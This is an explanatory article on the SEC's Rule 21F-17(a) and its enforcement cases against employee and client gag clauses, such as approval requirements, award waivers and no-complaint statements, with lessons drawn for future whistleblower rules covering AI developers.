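# What AI whistleblower rules can learn from the SEC's cases against employee gag clauses

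## What does the SEC rule on gag clauses forbid, and why was it written?

Rule 21F-17(a) is a one-sentence regulation of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices securities markets. It bars anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law. The rule took effect in August 2011. Since the first case under the rule, against the engineering contractor KBR in April 2015, the SEC has used it mostly against gag clauses, which are contract terms or company policies that stop or discourage a person from reporting or speaking about an employer's conduct. Legislators now writing whistleblower laws for companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) can draw on more than a decade of SEC cases that target the contract itself.

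In the release adopting the rule, the SEC (2011) observed that authorities struggle to detect and prosecute sophisticated securities fraud without help from people close to it. Congress had already learned this from the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, where whistleblowers helped to expose the companies while many of their colleagues kept silent. Moberly (2018), in *Confidentiality and Whistleblowing*, describes what followed as a series of moves and countermoves. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 and then several other laws that protected or paid whistleblowers, and companies responded with broad confidentiality terms. Employers have an advantage because they write the contracts. Employees typically sign them when they join or when they leave, and a departing employee's severance payment may depend on signing.

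### The contracts

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a promise to keep defined information confidential. Most NDAs have an ordinary purpose, such as keeping product designs from competitors, and the law generally supports them. Problems arise when the employer defines confidential information too broadly. Moberly gives the example of the sandwich chain Jimmy John's, which for years listed its menus as confidential. A definition that broad can easily cover evidence of misconduct, and the employer can then sue for breach of contract when an employee gives that evidence to a regulator.

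A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to say negative things about the employer, even if they are true and already public. A former employee who repeats a damaging fact reported in the newspapers doesn't violate an NDA but may well violate a non-disparagement clause.

Both promises often appear in a separation agreement, the contract that settles what an employer and a departing employee owe each other. The employee usually receives severance pay and in return gives a release, a promise to give up legal claims against the employer. The SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026), a settled order that the company accepted without admitting the findings, quotes one such agreement. About 148 people who left the shoe retailer between July 2020 and June 2024 signed agreements that allowed them to file a charge with a government agency, including the SEC. But by signing, they were also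 "waiving the right to receive any award of monetary or other benefits" that might result. The SEC treats this waiver as an obstacle to reporting because of how its whistleblower programme works.

### The Dodd-Frank whistleblower programme

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, the financial reform law that followed the 2008 crisis. The Act offers money, confidentiality and protection from retaliation to people who report to the SEC.

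The SEC pays an award to a whistleblower who voluntarily gives it original information that leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. The award is 10% to 30% of the sanctions (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026), and the SEC pays it only on money that it or another authority has collected. Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, counts 65 awards worth more than $158 million in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, up from 48 awards the year before.

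The Act bars SEC officials from disclosing information likely to reveal a whistleblower's identity. However, the agency may have to give that information to a defendant in a public proceeding, and it may share it with certain other authorities. People who want more protection can withhold their names even from the SEC by reporting through a lawyer, but they must identify themselves before they collect an award.

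The Act also forbids employers to dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten or harass an employee for reporting to the SEC. The employee can sue in federal court for reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs. The SEC can bring its own case too.

The SEC explained these inducements in economic terms. A potential whistleblower weighs the fear of losing a job or being shunned by colleagues against benefits such as the sense of doing the right thing, and the programme tries to encourage prompt reporting by changing that calculation. *De Facto Gag Clauses*, a 2014 article by Moberly, Thomas and Zuckerman, showed how employers could use contracts to discourage reporting again. They had seen agreements in which employees gave up any award, which removed the financial incentive. Other agreements required employees to report inside the company before going to the SEC, which would show the employer who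 the likely source was. General confidentiality terms brought back the fear of reprisal, because a company could use them to sue. Thomas and Zuckerman represent whistleblowers, so their account comes from one side of these disputes, but that work is also how they saw the contracts.

### The words of the rule

The SEC wrote Rule 21F-17(a) to stop private agreements from undoing what Congress had offered whistleblowers. Its current text appears in *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, in the eCFR, the government's online code of federal regulations. Under the rule, nobody may "take any action to impede an individual" who wants to contact the agency's staff about a possible securities violation. This includes "enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement", but the rule exempts certain agreements that protect information related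 to a client's legal representation.

A companion paragraph, Rule 21F-17(b), allows SEC staff to talk with an employee who has approached them, without the staff first asking the company's lawyer for consent. Professional ethics rules normally require a lawyer to seek such consent before contacting someone who has a lawyer in the matter. The SEC worried that the request alone would reveal who the whistleblower was. Several business groups opposed this paragraph because they feared it would weaken the confidentiality of legal advice. Paragraph (a), the basis for all the later cases about gag clauses, drew only supportive comments.

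Courts had been refusing to enforce such promises for years before the SEC wrote its rule, so it is fair to ask why the rule was needed. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Town of Newton v. Rumery* (1987), a promise is unenforceable if the harm to public policy outweighs the interest in holding people to it. Moberly and colleagues describe how a federal appeals court used similar reasoning in *EEOC v. Astra* (1996) to strike down settlement terms that kept employees from talking to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that handles job discrimination.

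The SEC answered that an attempt to enforce a confidentiality agreement could inhibit reports even if no court would uphold the agreement. This is persuasive, because few employees can predict how a judge would balance the interests, and an employee may have to be sued to find out. But a clause can also deter lawful reporting without any lawsuit or threat, which lawyers call a chilling effect. The 2011 release discussed attempts at enforcement and did not settle whether merely including a clause in a contract could break the rule.

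### Whom the rule binds, and what it leaves alone

The rule begins with "no person", which gives it an unusually wide reach. After the SEC settled with a broker-dealer and two investment advisers that had impeded their clients from reporting, Bishop remarked in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?* that the rule could seemingly apply to anyone.

The SEC has used that breadth. Its *Whistleblower Protections* (2024), a page from its whistleblower office, lists a case against Monolith Resources, a privately held company, alongside cases against publicly traded ones. It also describes cases outside employment. In one, a broker returned a customer's money under an agreement that barred the customer from discussing the matter with the SEC. In another, the SEC alleged that Collector's Coffee, a private company, and its founder would return investors' money only if the investors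 promised not to go to law enforcement, and then sued two investors they suspected of breaking that promise.

A violation does not require a contract. SEC staff warn on the same page that codes of conduct, compliance manuals and training materials can also break the rule. Conduct alone can break it too. The SEC brought a case against a company president who threatened, during an investigation, to fire employees who spoke to the agency. These explanations are the staff's views, which the Commission has neither approved nor disapproved, but the Commission itself brought the cases they are based on.

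The rule is much narrower in the communication it protects. It covers contact with SEC staff about possible securities violations, and the SEC stated in 2011 that the rule does not address whether confidentiality agreements are enforceable in other situations. If an employee gives a document to a newspaper or posts it online, Rule 21F-17(a) has no bearing on whether the employer can sue, even though the rule protects giving the same document to the SEC. A private company can violate securities law, for example by deceiving its investors, but a great deal of dangerous or unethical conduct involves no securities violation, so the rule does not protect reports about it.

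Only the SEC can enforce the rule. An employee who has signed an unlawful clause cannot sue over it under the rule, but anyone can report possible wrongdoing by sending the SEC a copy of the agreement as a tip. Moberly and colleagues thought a court would very likely refuse to enforce a contract that violated the rule, which would help an employee whose employer had sued over the contract. When they wrote, no court had ruled on such clauses under Dodd-Frank.

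Only the SEC can enforce the rule, so its effect depends on the agency's willingness to bring cases. The SEC brought none for more than three years after the rule took effect. In March 2014 Sean McKessy, then head of its whistleblower office, said publicly that the office was looking for offending agreements and would also pursue the lawyers who drafted them. The SEC brought the KBR case about a year later. It was still enforcing the rule in May 2026, when it issued the Foot Locker order.

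### Impeding a report and punishing one

Dodd-Frank forbids employers to retaliate against employees who report, and a separate SEC rule forbids anyone to impede a report. The SEC's staff consider that an obstacle can break the rule even if the person reports anyway. A single dispute can involve both prohibitions. In its case against the chief executive Adam Rogas, the SEC alleged that he restricted an employee's access to company systems to keep the employee from communicating with the agency, and that he later fired the same employee in retaliation.

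The difference became more important in 2018, when the Supreme Court decided in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* whether Dodd-Frank protects an employee who raises a concern only inside the company. The Act defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information to the SEC, but the SEC had argued in many court briefs that employees who reported internally deserved protection too. Before the decision, Moberly recorded that one appeals court had required a report to the SEC and two had protected employees who reported internally. The justices ruled 9–0 that the provision does not extend to someone who has not reported a securities violation to the SEC, according to SCOTUSblog's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*. In 2020 the agency amended its rules to match, and an employee must now have reported to it in writing before the retaliation happens.

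Employees who complain only to a manager therefore have to rely mainly on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers internal reports by employees of publicly traded companies and of their contractors. The Act has been a weak substitute. Moberly reviewed more than 700 administrative decisions from its early years and found that whistleblowers won 3.6% of the cases that investigators decided and 6.5% of those that went to an administrative law judge.

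After *Digital Realty*, an employee who obeys a gag clause and stays away from the SEC also forgoes Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation. The decision does not limit Rule 21F-17(a) in the same way, because the SEC changed "a whistleblower" in the draft to "an individual" before adopting the rule. The rule therefore protects people who have not yet reported anything, who are the people a gag clause is most likely to stop.

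A regulator of AI companies would also have to rely heavily on staff, because outsiders can see little of how an unreleased model behaves or what its developer knows about the dangers. Those staff commonly sign broad confidentiality terms, and many hold equity worth far more than an ordinary severance payment. This combination drew wide attention when OpenAI's exit agreements became public in 2024. Rule 21F-17(a) already applies to these companies, but it protects a warning about a dangerous model only if the warning also concerns a possible securities violation and goes to the SEC.

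## Which clauses did the SEC find unlawful?

The SEC has objected to several kinds of contract terms that discourage reporting. Some make employees ask permission first, some require a large payment for any disclosure, and some allow the report but take away the award for it. A single contract often combined several of these terms, and companies that removed one sometimes left another in place. Almost all the findings come from settled orders, so they record the SEC's reading of its own rule, which the companies chose not to contest.

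### Approval and notice requirements

An approval or notice requirement makes a person ask or at least tell the employer before contacting a regulator. KBR had such a requirement in a confidentiality statement for witnesses in its internal investigations. The company regularly received employee complaints about illegal or unethical conduct, and its investigators typically interviewed staff about them, including the people who had complained. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of KBR, Inc* (2015), investigators had witnesses sign the statement at the start of the interview. Witnesses could not discuss the interview or its subject "without the prior authorization of the Law Department", and the company could dismiss them if they did.

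The statement made no exception for regulators. A witness who had seen a securities violation would have needed permission from the company's own lawyers to report it. The SEC's *Companies Cannot Stifle Whistleblowers in Confidentiality Agreements* (2015) explains that some of these investigations concerned possible securities violations, so the risk was real. KBR (2015) answered that it had meant only to protect the integrity and confidentiality of privileged internal investigations. That aim is legitimate, since witnesses who compare accounts can spoil an inquiry. But KBR could have exempted regulators and still kept its witnesses from talking to each other.

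The SEC (2021) found a broader requirement in the compliance manual of Guggenheim Securities, a broker-dealer with more than 600 registered representatives. From April 2016, a year after the KBR case, the manual "strictly prohibited" employees "from initiating contact with any Regulator", including the SEC, unless the legal or compliance department had agreed first. The ban covered any subject, even an employee's own registration with FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body. Employees confirmed in writing, when they joined and every year after, that they had read the manual and would follow it. The firm repeated the ban in its training for 2018 and 2019.

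This section of the manual originally covered inquiries from regulators, and a firm has good reason to coordinate its answers to those. The added wording extended the lawyers' control to conversations that employees wanted to start themselves.

A clause that requires employees to notify their employer before disclosing information exposes a whistleblower just as surely as one that requires them to ask permission. The SEC's *In the Matter of BlueLinx Holdings Inc* (2016) concerns a building products distributor. Most of its severance agreements required departing employees to notify its legal department, or get the department's consent, before disclosing confidential information, even when the law compelled the disclosure. In the SEC's view, employees had to choose between "identifying themselves to the company as whistleblowers" and risking their severance pay. Dodd-Frank's promise of confidentiality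 does little for employees in that position, because the SEC cannot protect a whistleblower's name once the employer has it.

### Confidentiality terms with no exception

Many confidentiality clauses do not mention regulators. Their effect depends on what the employee thinks they cover and on the consequences of being wrong.

An employee of Anheuser-Busch InBev's subsidiary in India stopped talking to the SEC because of a secrecy clause in his separation agreement. In 2010 and 2011 he had warned the brewer that a joint venture might be paying off government officials through outside sales promoters. The subsidiary ended his employment in early 2012, and he signed the agreement late that year after mediation. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Anheuser-Busch InBev SA/NV* (2016), he agreed to "keep in strict secrecy and confidence" the subsidiary's confidential information and to pay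 $250,000 if he didn't. He had been speaking to SEC staff voluntarily, but stopped after signing because he believed that the agreement prohibited it and that he might have to pay. He resumed only after the SEC issued a subpoena.

The SEC later found that the promoters had made improper payments to officials to obtain beer orders and longer brewing hours, so the clause had interrupted the agency's contact with a witness to a real violation. The clause did not single out the SEC, but its broad promise of secrecy and fixed sum for a breach were enough to interrupt that contact. Lawyers call such a sum liquidated damages. The parties set the amount in advance, and the employer does not have to prove what a breach cost.

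The SEC (2022) found that thousands of new employees at Brink's, which transports cash and valuables, signed the company's confidentiality agreement each year. According to *Armored to the Brink*, an account of the case by the law firm Norris McLaughlin, employees needed the "prior written authorization" of an executive officer before they could disclose confidential information to anyone outside the company. Employees who did so without authorization owed $75,000 plus the company's legal costs.

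The SEC's reasoning, reproduced in NYU's database entry *The Brink's Company*, was close to its reasoning about BlueLinx. Employees had to identify themselves to the company or risk owing it money. The threat was heavier than BlueLinx's in one respect, because a BlueLinx employee stood to lose severance pay, while a Brink's employee could end up in debt to a former employer, probably for more than a year's wages in the case of a guard or driver.

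Brink's had notice of the problem. On 3 April 2015, two days after the KBR order, its outside lawyers sent it a memo recommending that public companies review their employment agreements. The memo suggested that they consider a carve-out, which is contract language stating that nothing in the agreement limits reporting to government agencies. The law firm Willkie recounts that Brink's made no such change and added the $75,000 provision about a week after the memo. In January 2017 the company added whistleblower language to its severance agreements for executives, but new rank-and-file employees kept signing the old terms until April 2019.

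SEC commissioner Hester Peirce (2022) objected in *A Caution on the Limits of Authority* that the settlement's replacement wording exceeded the agency's powers, but she agreed that Brink's had broken the rule.

### Non-disparagement clauses that name regulators

People who left NeuStar, a company that provided data services to telephone networks, promised to avoid "any communication that disparages, denigrates, maligns or impugns NeuStar". The clause covered communication with a list of audiences, including bankers, journalists, customers and regulators, and named the SEC first among the regulators. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of NeuStar, Inc* (2016), at least 246 employees signed between August 2011 and May 2015. Anyone who broke the promise forfeited all but $100 of their severance pay.

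NeuStar's clause barred disparaging the company to the SEC unless NeuStar authorised it in writing or the law required it. A report of securities fraud inevitably disparages the company, so agreeing to this clause was almost the same as agreeing not to report fraud.

The SEC found that NeuStar's clause had impeded at least one former employee from communicating with the agency, although it knew of no attempt by NeuStar to enforce the clause. This case and the Anheuser-Busch InBev witness are direct evidence that wording alone can silence someone. In the orders against KBR, Guggenheim, Health Net, BlackRock and Foot Locker, the SEC knew of nobody whom the clauses had kept from contacting it. That is weak evidence that the clauses were harmless, because people who obey a gag clause have no reason to tell the regulator about it.

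The case did not make non-disparagement clauses unlawful in general. NeuStar removed regulators from the list of parties to whom former employees could not criticise the company, and added a sentence permitting contact with federal agencies. The SEC did not require it to let former employees criticise the company to journalists, investors or customers.

### Award waivers

An award waiver lets a person report but makes them give up any whistleblower award. The Foot Locker agreement is a recent example. The SEC first penalised such waivers in August 2016, when it brought cases against BlueLinx and the health insurer Health Net within a week of each other. About 160 BlueLinx employees had signed agreements containing both the notice requirement and a clause "waiving the right to any monetary recovery" from a complaint to an agency.

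Health Net's waiver specifically targeted the SEC's whistleblower programme. In August 2011, the month Rule 21F-17 took effect, the company revised its severance agreements so that departing employees gave up "the right to file an application for award for original information" under Section 21F, the part of the law that created the awards. About 600 employees had signed that version by June 2013, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Health Net, Inc* (2016).

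BlackRock, the asset manager, introduced a waiver two months after Health Net did and kept it until March 2016. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of BlackRock, Inc* (2017), 1,067 departing employees gave up "any right to recovery of, incentives for reporting of misconduct". The waiver applied to conduct before the date of the agreement, which a departing employee is most likely to know about. The agreement did not prohibit anyone from contacting the SEC, and BlackRock had dropped the waiver before the agency's staff contacted the company.

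Foot Locker used its waiver with senior executives, directors and employees in finance, legal, supply chain and operations. Several of these groups are well placed to notice a securities violation. The company started removing the waiver in March 2024, also before the SEC contacted it. However, it failed to update all its templates, so people kept signing the old wording until June.

These cases depend on a wider reading of the rule than the KBR case did. The rule forbids anyone to impede communication with the SEC, and a person who has waived an award can still communicate. The SEC reasoned that BlackRock had "directly targeted" the whistleblower programme by removing its financial incentives. It relied on a 2010 report in which the Senate banking committee treated the minimum payout as critical to someone weighing the "enormous risk" of exposing a fraud. A company could reply that many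 whistleblowers act from conscience, and that an adult may reasonably give up an uncertain award for guaranteed severance pay.

### An award waiver in numbers

All the figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose that a departing employee knows of a fraud that could lead to $20 million in sanctions, and that the SEC would collect the full amount. An award of 20% would be $4 million. If the employee sees a 5% chance of reaching that outcome, the expected award, which is the average over many such gambles, is:

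$20 million × 20% × 5% = $200,000

Now suppose that the employer offers $50,000 in severance pay.

| Employee's choice | Severance pay | Expected award | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign an agreement with no waiver | $50,000 | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| Sign an agreement with a waiver | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Refuse to sign | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |

On average, an employee who signs the waiver gives up $200,000 in award money for $50,000 in severance pay. The expected award equals the severance pay when the chance of an award is 1.25%, so refusing pays better on average if the chance is any higher.

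Few people would decide based on average payouts, however. The severance pay is certain and arrives soon, while an employee who refuses it has a 95% chance of getting nothing. Economists often model this kind of caution by assuming that a person values each doubling of their wealth equally. Under that assumption, someone with $100,000 in savings would value a 5% chance of $4 million at only about $20,000, so they would sign and take the $50,000 severance.

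The waiver affects whether an employee reports after signing. The agreement permits reports, so the employee keeps the severance pay either way and only has to weigh the expected award against the cost of reporting. Suppose the expected award is $200,000 and reporting would cost the employee $100,000 in legal fees and lost job prospects. The waiver turns an expected net gain of $100,000 into an expected net loss of $100,000. Some people would still report out of a sense of duty, but anyone who needed the award to cover the cost would not.

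The example also overstates the typical employee's bargaining position, because it assumes that the employee already knows about the fraud. Many people who leave a company know of no violation, so they would value a possible award at close to zero and sign without much thought. If they later realise that something they saw was illegal, a waiver like BlackRock's already covers any award for reporting it.

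### No-complaint statements

A no-complaint statement declares that the signer has not filed a complaint with any government agency. Between 2011 and 2022, CBRE, a commercial property company, required departing employees to sign one to receive separation pay. In the last two years, 884 people signed, according to Bisnow's *CBRE Hit With $375K Penalty For Violating SEC’s Whistleblower Protection Rule*.

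The statement concerned only the past and forbade nothing, but the SEC (2023) found that CBRE had impeded potential whistleblowers by making the pay conditional on it. An employee who has already reported in confidence can sign a false statement and hope that the company never finds out, or tell the truth and give up both secrecy and, probably, the money. Even refusing to sign without giving a reason would make an employer suspicious.

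The statement can also delay reports. An employee who expects to leave soon and knows the exit papers include it has a reason to wait until after signing to contact the SEC.

The law firm Davis Polk observed that many separation agreements contain this provision. Employers want it because they are paying to settle a departing employee's claims and would like to know whether any are already under way. That is a good enough reason to ask about lawsuits over unpaid wages or unfair dismissal, but a much weaker reason to ask about tips to the SEC, because an employee who sends one isn't asking the company for anything. CBRE's statement covered complaints to any court or agency, so it included both lawsuits and SEC tips.

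### Releases for clients

In its January 2024 order, the SEC found that from 2020 to July 2023 J.P. Morgan Securities regularly asked advisory clients and brokerage customers to agree to a confidential release when it gave them a credit or settlement worth more than $1,000. Debevoise (2024), a law firm, noted that the release also covered attempts to "solicit others to institute any action" against J.P. Morgan Securities over events concerning the accounts.

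A client has no job to lose, so the pressure comes from the payment. The firm offers to cover all or part of a loss, and the client signs to receive the money. The amounts could be small, and $1,000 is little to pay for the silence of someone who may have been the victim of a violation and holds the account statements that would help prove it.

### Conduct without a clause

The SEC has also applied the rule to obstruction of whistleblowers that didn't involve a contract. In 2015, the SEC asked HomeStreet, a Seattle bank, for documents about its accounting. The bank assumed that a whistleblower had prompted the request and tried to identify the person. It suggested to one suspect that it might refuse to pay that person's legal costs in the investigation. The SEC treated this conduct as a violation in its January 2017 order. The agency had already received a report, but an investigation requires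 many further conversations, and trying to identify the source discourages the source and everyone else who might help.

The case against David Hansen is harder to fit to the rule. Hansen co-founded NS8, the technology company that Adam Rogas ran. An employee told the SEC, and then Hansen, that the company was inflating its customer numbers. Hansen took part in cutting off the employee's system access, and Rogas later fired the employee. In April 2022 the SEC settled with Hansen over his part in cutting off the access. Peirce objected that the order did not explain how Hansen had hindered the employee from communicating with the agency. Her objection has some force, because a person without a company login can still telephone the SEC. But losing access makes it harder to gather or check the evidence that a useful tip needs.

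### Carve-outs that failed

Several of these companies already had a carve-out, and the SEC penalised them anyway because the wording left part of the obstacle in place.

After 2015, CBRE added a provision that its agreement did not prohibit employees from filing charges with the SEC or taking part in its investigations, but employees still had to declare that they had filed no complaint so far. Cooley PubCo (2023) quotes the SEC's explanation that the carve-out was "prospective in application" and therefore did not fix the problem. It protected future reports, but employees who had already reported still faced the same choice as before. Davis Polk compared this with the case against Monolith, where a carve-out had also failed to protect the company.

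One version of BlueLinx's older agreements barred employees from sharing confidential information "unless compelled by law and after notice to BlueLinx". About eighteen people signed agreements with this or similar wording between September 2011 and mid-2013. The exception covers a subpoena or a court order, but the SEC can subpoena only people it knows about. The Anheuser-Busch InBev witness resumed contact after a subpoena, but he had already come forward, and someone who had never approached the agency would probably not have received one.

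J.P. Morgan's carve-out was somewhat wider because it did not require legal compulsion. Stradley Ronon (2024), another law firm, reports that clients were "neither prohibited nor restricted from responding to any inquiry about this settlement" from the SEC and other authorities. The SEC held that the release still prohibited clients from "affirmatively reporting" to its staff, which meant they could not volunteer information that would prompt an inquiry. Most tips are unsolicited, so permission to respond does little for a whistleblower programme.

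Health Net's carve-out came closest to the wording of the rule. In June 2013 the company deleted the explicit reference to SEC awards from its agreement and added that nothing in the agreement would "impede the employee from communicating directly with" a government regulator. But employees still waived any individual monetary recovery from a proceeding based on what they had told an agency, which removed a financial incentive to report. The SEC found that the 2011 and 2013 versions both violated the rule.

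Some carve-outs also left employees to work out the law. BlueLinx's 2013 agreement let an employee file a charge with the SEC "if applicable law requires that Employee be permitted to do so". Health Net's waiver of the right to money applied "to the maximum extent permitted by law". An employee with severance pay at stake could not easily know whether the law protected the report or invalidated the waiver, though a securities lawyer might have concluded that it did.

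Guggenheim's parent company had a much better carve-out in its code of conduct, which also applied to Guggenheim Securities. From July 2016, the code provided that no company policy or agreement prohibited employees from reporting a possible violation to a government agency, with or without notice to the company. That should have overridden the ban in the subsidiary's manual, but the manual required staff to follow the more restrictive policy when the two differed, unless explicitly told otherwise. An employee who read both documents carefully could still conclude that the ban applied.

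## Can a clause break the rule if nobody enforced it?

According to the SEC, a company breaks Rule 21F-17(a) by giving a gag clause to someone who might otherwise report, even if the company never invokes the clause and nobody can show that it stopped a report. Most of the support for this view comes from settlements. The main court decision, *SEC v. Collector's Coffee*, supports it for clauses that openly forbid contact with regulators.

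### The SEC's reasoning

The argument starts from the rule's words "any action". Writing a contract and handing it to an employee is an action, and enforcement appears only after the word "including", as an example of what the rule forbids. An employee who believes the clause may decide not to call the SEC, and the company has then hindered that call without doing anything more. The SEC called this risk a potential chilling effect when it announced the KBR case. The agency also cannot observe calls that people decide not to make, so if it had to find someone a clause had silenced before it could act, the most effective clauses would be the hardest to punish.

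In the KBR order, the SEC found a violation although it was "unaware of any instances" of enforcement or of a silenced employee. KBR's chief executive, Stuart Bradie, responded that the SEC knew of no such instances "because we have never done so". Bradie could know whether KBR had enforced the statement, but not whether a witness had read it and kept quiet.

The SEC has kept to this position. In September 2024 it settled with seven public companies, mainly over award waivers. Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the SEC's Latest Enforcement Sweep Regarding Violations* notes that the SEC did not determine that any of the seven had enforced the terms, or that any employee had declined to speak to its staff. The SEC needed only to find that the companies had "created impediments to participation in the Commission's whistleblower program".

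The Foot Locker order of May 2026 follows the same pattern, as Troutman's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) explains. It was the first such settlement since January 2025 and the first under the SEC's current chair, Paul Atkins, according to Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026), so the SEC has kept applying the theory under new leadership. Freshfields' *The Foot Locker Signal in a Fragmenting Whistleblower System* (2026) calls the rule "prophylactic in the purest sense" because the SEC does not need to show that anyone suffered harm or stayed silent.

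### Objections to the theory

The SEC treats a clause as a violation if it is likely to discourage reports. The rule's phrase "to impede" could be read to require that the company wanted to stop reports or that someone was actually hindered, but the SEC requires neither.

The KBR case shows how broad this reading is. The law firm Brooks Pierce pointed out that KBR wrote its statement before Dodd-Frank, so it could not have aimed the statement at the new whistleblower programme. The statement also did not mention the SEC. A critic could argue that such a general clause impedes nobody, because a sensible reader would assume that it does not cover reports to the authorities.

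However, the Anheuser-Busch InBev witness stopped talking to the SEC because of a general clause like this. His case shows that such clauses can do harm, but he also faced a $250,000 payment for any breach. An ordinary NDA with no stated penalty is a weaker deterrent, and neither order contains a test for when a deterrent is too weak to violate the rule.

One critic, the lawyer and later US labor secretary Eugene Scalia, thought that orders like KBR's could lead to widespread leaking of trade secrets, according to Brooks Pierce. The rule gives little reason for this fear, because a company can still sue an employee who gives its designs to a competitor.

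A more serious problem is that the SEC built its standard through settlements. A settled order does not bind other companies, as the SEC acknowledges in a footnote to the Foot Locker order, but lawyers still cite each settlement when they advise their next client. Holland & Knight's *Overblown?* reports Commissioner Peirce's warning that the SEC should not use settlements to obtain compliance with requirements "it lacks statutory authority to impose". Peirce called the Hansen order an "undisciplined interpretation" of the rule. The employee had contacted the SEC a month before losing system access, and Peirce saw no evidence that Hansen knew about the tip.

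A company that faces a modest penalty has little reason to spend more than that on a trial, even if it expects to win. The SEC can reply that these companies had good lawyers and were free to fight, but their decision to settle is still poor evidence of what a judge would uphold. The settlements are more useful for predicting what the SEC will pursue.

KBR could also complain that it had little warning. The only examples in the rule were enforcing a confidentiality agreement and threatening to enforce one, and KBR had done neither. McKessy had publicly warned of such cases about a year earlier, but a staff member's remarks are weak notice. According to Brooks Pierce, the securities lawyer Tom Gorman wondered whether the SEC could have issued a report of investigation instead of a penalty. Such a report sets out the agency's view of the law and would have warned other companies just as effectively.

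This complaint became weaker for some clauses in October 2016, when the SEC's examination office published a list of terms that could contribute to a violation. *The SEC Clears the Path for Investors as Potential Whistleblowers* (Kustin, Nowak and colleagues, 2019) summarises the list, which included approval and notice requirements, and confidentiality terms with no exception for voluntary contact with the SEC. A company that kept using those terms after that had little excuse.

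BlackRock had a better excuse than Foot Locker because it dropped its waiver of whistleblower awards before the SEC first penalised any company for such a clause. Foot Locker was still using its waiver years after those first cases.

Award waivers are also the hardest clauses to fit to the wording of the rule, because people who sign them can still communicate with the SEC. The agency argued again in its 2024 orders that a waiver removes the financial incentive to report. That effect on behaviour is plausible, but it is a weaker basis for reading the rule to prohibit waivers, because many other things also make reporting less attractive. A generous salary, for example, gives an employee more to lose, and nobody thinks that high pay breaks the rule.

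The SEC can distinguish the two cases because a salary has other purposes, while a waiver of SEC awards does little except remove the reward for reporting. But its legal position would be stronger if it amended the rule to cover award waivers explicitly. Companies could then comment on the change before it took effect, and a court would not have to decide whether "communicating" includes being paid for the information.

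### Collector's Coffee

According to Zuckerman Law's *SEC Prevails in Case Challenging its Anti-Gag Rule*, the SEC had brought 14 cases under the rule by July 2021, and no penalised company had challenged the agency's authority until shortly before then. The challenge came from Collector's Coffee and its founder, Mykalai Kontilai, whom the SEC had sued for fraud in 2019. The company raised about $23 million between April 2014 and December 2018, mostly on false claims about an online marketplace for collectibles.

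The case involved two agreements with investors who wanted their money back. In 2015 the company paid $50,015 to buy back the shares of a group that had complained. The investors promised not to try to prompt an investigation by contacting any third party, including "governmental or administrative agencies or enforcement bodies". In 2017 the company agreed to return $1.5 million to two other investors, who had sued it. They promised not to initiate communications with agencies such as the SEC, although they could still respond to a subpoena.

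The defendants argued that investors could validly give up their right to report in exchange for money. Gorenstein, the magistrate judge who first considered the motion, rejected this argument in *Report and Recommendation* (May 2021), reasoning that a settlement agreement has to give way to a valid regulation that forbids one of its terms. Gorenstein did not decide whether the SEC had the power to make the rule, but assumed the rule was valid because the defendants had argued the point so poorly.

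The defendants argued that the law behind the rule protects only employees, so the SEC could not extend the rule to investors. According to Kramer Levin's *SEC Whistleblower Protection Rule Not Restricted to Employee Whistleblowers*, District Judge Victor Marrero rejected this argument on 21 July 2021 because Congress had defined a whistleblower as "any individual" who gives the SEC information. He also rejected the company's claim that it had a First Amendment right to sue over the agreement, holding that nobody has such a right to enforce an illegal term.

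In November 2021, Marrero found the defendants liable under the rule without a trial (*Decision and Order*). Arnold & Porter's *In Case of First Impression, Federal Court Rules that Whistleblower Protections Extend* (2022) calls this the first federal court ruling on whether the protections extend to outside investors. The decision left some doubt about unenforced clauses because Marrero relied on two facts together. The defendants had signed agreements that expressly barred contact with the SEC, and they had sued over one of the agreements and told other investors about the lawsuit.

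When setting penalties in March 2025, Marrero (2025), in *United States Securities and Exchange Commission v. Collector's Coffee Inc. et al*, treated the 2015 agreement, the 2017 agreement and the lawsuit over the 2017 agreement as three separate violations. The company had to pay $400,000 for entering into the 2015 agreement, although the lawsuit concerned only the later one. For the 2017 agreement, the penalties for signing and suing were $576,158 each.

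The penalty for the 2015 agreement is the best judicial support for the SEC's theory. Kustin and colleagues noted in 2019 that the SEC did not claim the 2015 clause had kept those investors from speaking, or that the company had threatened to enforce it. The clause may well have kept them silent, since the SEC began to investigate only when it noticed the 2017 lawsuit, two years after the first group had complained and signed. Marrero linked the restrictions to the fraud going undetected for years, which led to near-total losses for other investors.

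This support has limits. Both clauses barred investors from approaching government agencies, so Marrero did not have to decide whether a general NDA or an award waiver breaks the rule. According to Gorenstein, the defendants also did not deny that the rule's literal text covered their conduct. Neither judge therefore had to analyze the argument that an unenforced clause impedes nobody. Other judges may follow the decision, but a district court ruling does not bind them.

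### The rule after Loper Bright

Marrero upheld the rule in 2021, when the *Chevron* doctrine still required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

A challenger could use this change to revive an objection in Allen Matkins' *Still More On Whether The SEC Exceeded Its Authority*. The law firm notes that Congress forbade an "employer" to retaliate, while the SEC's rule binds every "person", and that the word "impede" does not appear in the statute. Marrero's answer, that a whistleblower can be any individual, only partly answers the objection because it doesn't settle whom Congress wanted to restrain, only whom it wanted to protect.

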